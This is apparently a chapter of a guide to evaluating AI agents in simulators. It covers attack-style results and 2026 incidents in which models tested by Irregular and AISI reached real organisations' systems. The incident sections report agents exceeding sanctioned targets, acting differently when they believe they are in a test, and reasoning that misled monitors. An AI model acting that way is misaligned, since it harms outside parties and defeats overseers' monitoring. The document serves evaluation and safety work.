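Even the wording of a scenario can change the result completely. The table shows how often the same agent committed the violation under each of Kahani and colleagues' two styles of attack when no monitor was present. Each cell covers 50 conversations.

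| Attack | Reworded requests | Published prompt first |
|---|---|---|
| Shop: recall after erasure | 4% | 96% |
| Airline: false claim of consent | 38% | 98% |
| Clinic: false claim of consent | 100% | 0% |

A developer who had used only the reworded requests would have concluded that the shop's agent almost never discloses erased data. Neither style is consistently the harder test, so the developer couldn't have avoided this mistake by picking the harder one. The exact rates will differ for newer models.

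The shop can reduce the bias by asking people who haven't read the rules to write some of the scenarios, and by basing others on past customer requests, with invented names and details. It also has to decide how many times to repeat each scenario. AISI has released optstop, a free tool that keeps running a test where the results are still uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise enough. This saves computing time but doesn't fill gaps in the set of scenarios.

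### When the simulator is connected to the real world

A simulated run shouldn't affect anything outside the simulator. In 2026 several AI companies discovered that some of their tests had done so.

Irregular is a security company that tests new models for AI developers. In some of its tests, a model has to find hidden information in the systems of a fictional company. During such tests in May 2026, Google's Gemini entered the protected systems of three real companies. Google confirmed this on September 18, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). Irregular said similar incidents with other developers' models had the same cause.

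Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that internet access was unintentionally available and that the name of a fictional company matched a real web domain. Irregular normally checks for such matches but missed this one. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said, "In all three of these instances, the model stopped" (Business Today's *Now, Google Gemini becomes latest AI model to break out*). Google also said the companies suffered no damage and that it didn't consider the behaviour misalignment, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).

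Nobody noticed the problem for more than two months. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began to review its own tests on July 23, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and found that Claude models had also reached real organisations' systems during Irregular's exercises. Anthropic told Irregular on July 27. OpenAI (2026) says that Irregular notified it of a similar incident on July 29, and Irregular told Sabin that it had notified all the relevant labs in late July. The earliest incident that Anthropic has since found dates from January.

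Irregular says the incidents were hard to detect because they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and because the agents' task was to attack something, so ordinary security software also flagged much of their legitimate work. In any simulated test, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a set of 1,000. The shop would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

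Anthropic's first search, which examined about 141,000 runs, also overlooked a group of runs that had internet access and contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, using an automatic filter to select 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding known incidents is a useful test of a search, but four is a small sample. By the Wilson formula, finding four out of four is compatible with missing up to 49% of such incidents.

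The written rules also had a gap. Anthropic's prompts told Claude it had no internet access but didn't specify which systems were off limits. A validation layer checking the runs against those prompts would have had no rule about which systems Claude could target. Anthropic thinks that clearly stating which systems were permitted would probably have prevented the incidents.

In one case the internet connection was deliberate. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026, in which the agents could go online to download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI found no resulting harm. It detected the activity through its general security monitoring, because it had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. It is now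 adding such monitoring.

The shop's agent is much less likely to attack anyone, but its simulator could still send a test email to a real person. Before each set of runs, a script should try to reach systems outside the simulator and confirm that it can't. Irregular recommends checking invented names again before every run, since people register new domains all the time. For email and web addresses, the shop can avoid this by using names that end in ".example", which nobody can register.

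### What agents do when they believe they are in a test

An agent that thinks it is in a test may behave unusually well, which makes the violation report too favourable. It may also behave worse than usual because it thinks nobody can get hurt. The evidence from the 2026 incidents is mostly about the second possibility. By Google's account, Gemini attacked systems it took for part of the exercise and stopped when it realised they belonged to real companies. If this is right, its behaviour depended on whether it believed it was in a test, and a properly sealed simulator would have shown the attack but not the decision to stop.

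Anthropic studied its own incidents in more detail. Besides reading the transcripts, its researchers restarted the models from chosen points and, in some experiments, altered the evidence in front of them. The three models that they examined differed:

| Model | What it concluded during the incident | What the reruns showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet it could reach was simulated. | Stronger signs of reality made little difference. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. |
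| Internal research model | It was on a replica of the whole internet. Late in the run it realised that this was wrong, and it stopped. | In most reruns it continued the attack. |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was a real company but part of the exercise. | It attacked much less often when clues showed that nobody had authorised this. |

The internal model's result is a reason to be cautious about single runs. In its first account, in July, Anthropic treated the model's decision to stop as an encouraging sign, but the reruns suggest that the model may have stopped by chance.

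A model's own statements are a poor measure of whether it has recognised a test. Mythos 5, for example, repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. But when researchers showed other copies of the model the same tool results one at a time, without the history, those copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. In several places, Mythos 5 responded to signs of the real internet by noting that its next step would work whether the system was real or simulated. It was also more likely to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

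Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards the conclusion that let it continue. It regrets using what Claude had written to make strong claims in July about what Claude believed. This is also a reason for some caution about Google's account of Gemini, which includes a similar claim about what the model realised.

Anthropic replayed the incidents through its new monitors. The monitors that read the model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the reasoning misled them into classifying the environment as simulated, but they caught the other incidents.

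Anthropic then recreated the situation in an actual simulator. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. They might have refused on the real internet, so the 30% could overestimate how often they would act this way there. But Mythos 5 had also written that its environment was simulated while it attacked real systems. Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply outside the simulator.

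Anthropic's prompts told the models that the exercise was a simulation, so the incidents show how models act when they believe they are in a simulation, not how well they can recognise a disguised test. The models had instructions to attack and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products. Anthropic considers the same behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. AISI can't be certain when its agents thought they were in a test, and it describes its findings so far as mixed.

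But the incidents do show that careful tests can miss a serious problem. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. In some of AISI's runs, too, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules, although agents also misbehaved in runs without this fault. The shop should therefore include scenarios in which no permitted action will satisfy the customer, such as an angry request to refund a 45-day-old order.

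The shop can also measure whether signs of a test affect its agent by running each scenario in two versions, one with customers called "Test User 1" and "Test User 2" and another with realistic names, order histories and spelling mistakes. If the agent skips the date check in 2% of the obvious tests and 10% of the realistic ones, the shop should trust the 10% more and suspect that the rate with real customers is higher still. If the rates are equal, being tested may not change the agent's behaviour, or the agent may have recognised both versions as tests.

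Only real use can settle how far the simulated report can be trusted. The shop could start by giving the agent a small share of its real customers, with the same rules and validation layer, and compare the violation rates with the simulator's for similar requests. Because real money would be at stake, the shop would want the layer to block forbidden refunds, so the simulated runs used for comparison should also have blocking switched on.
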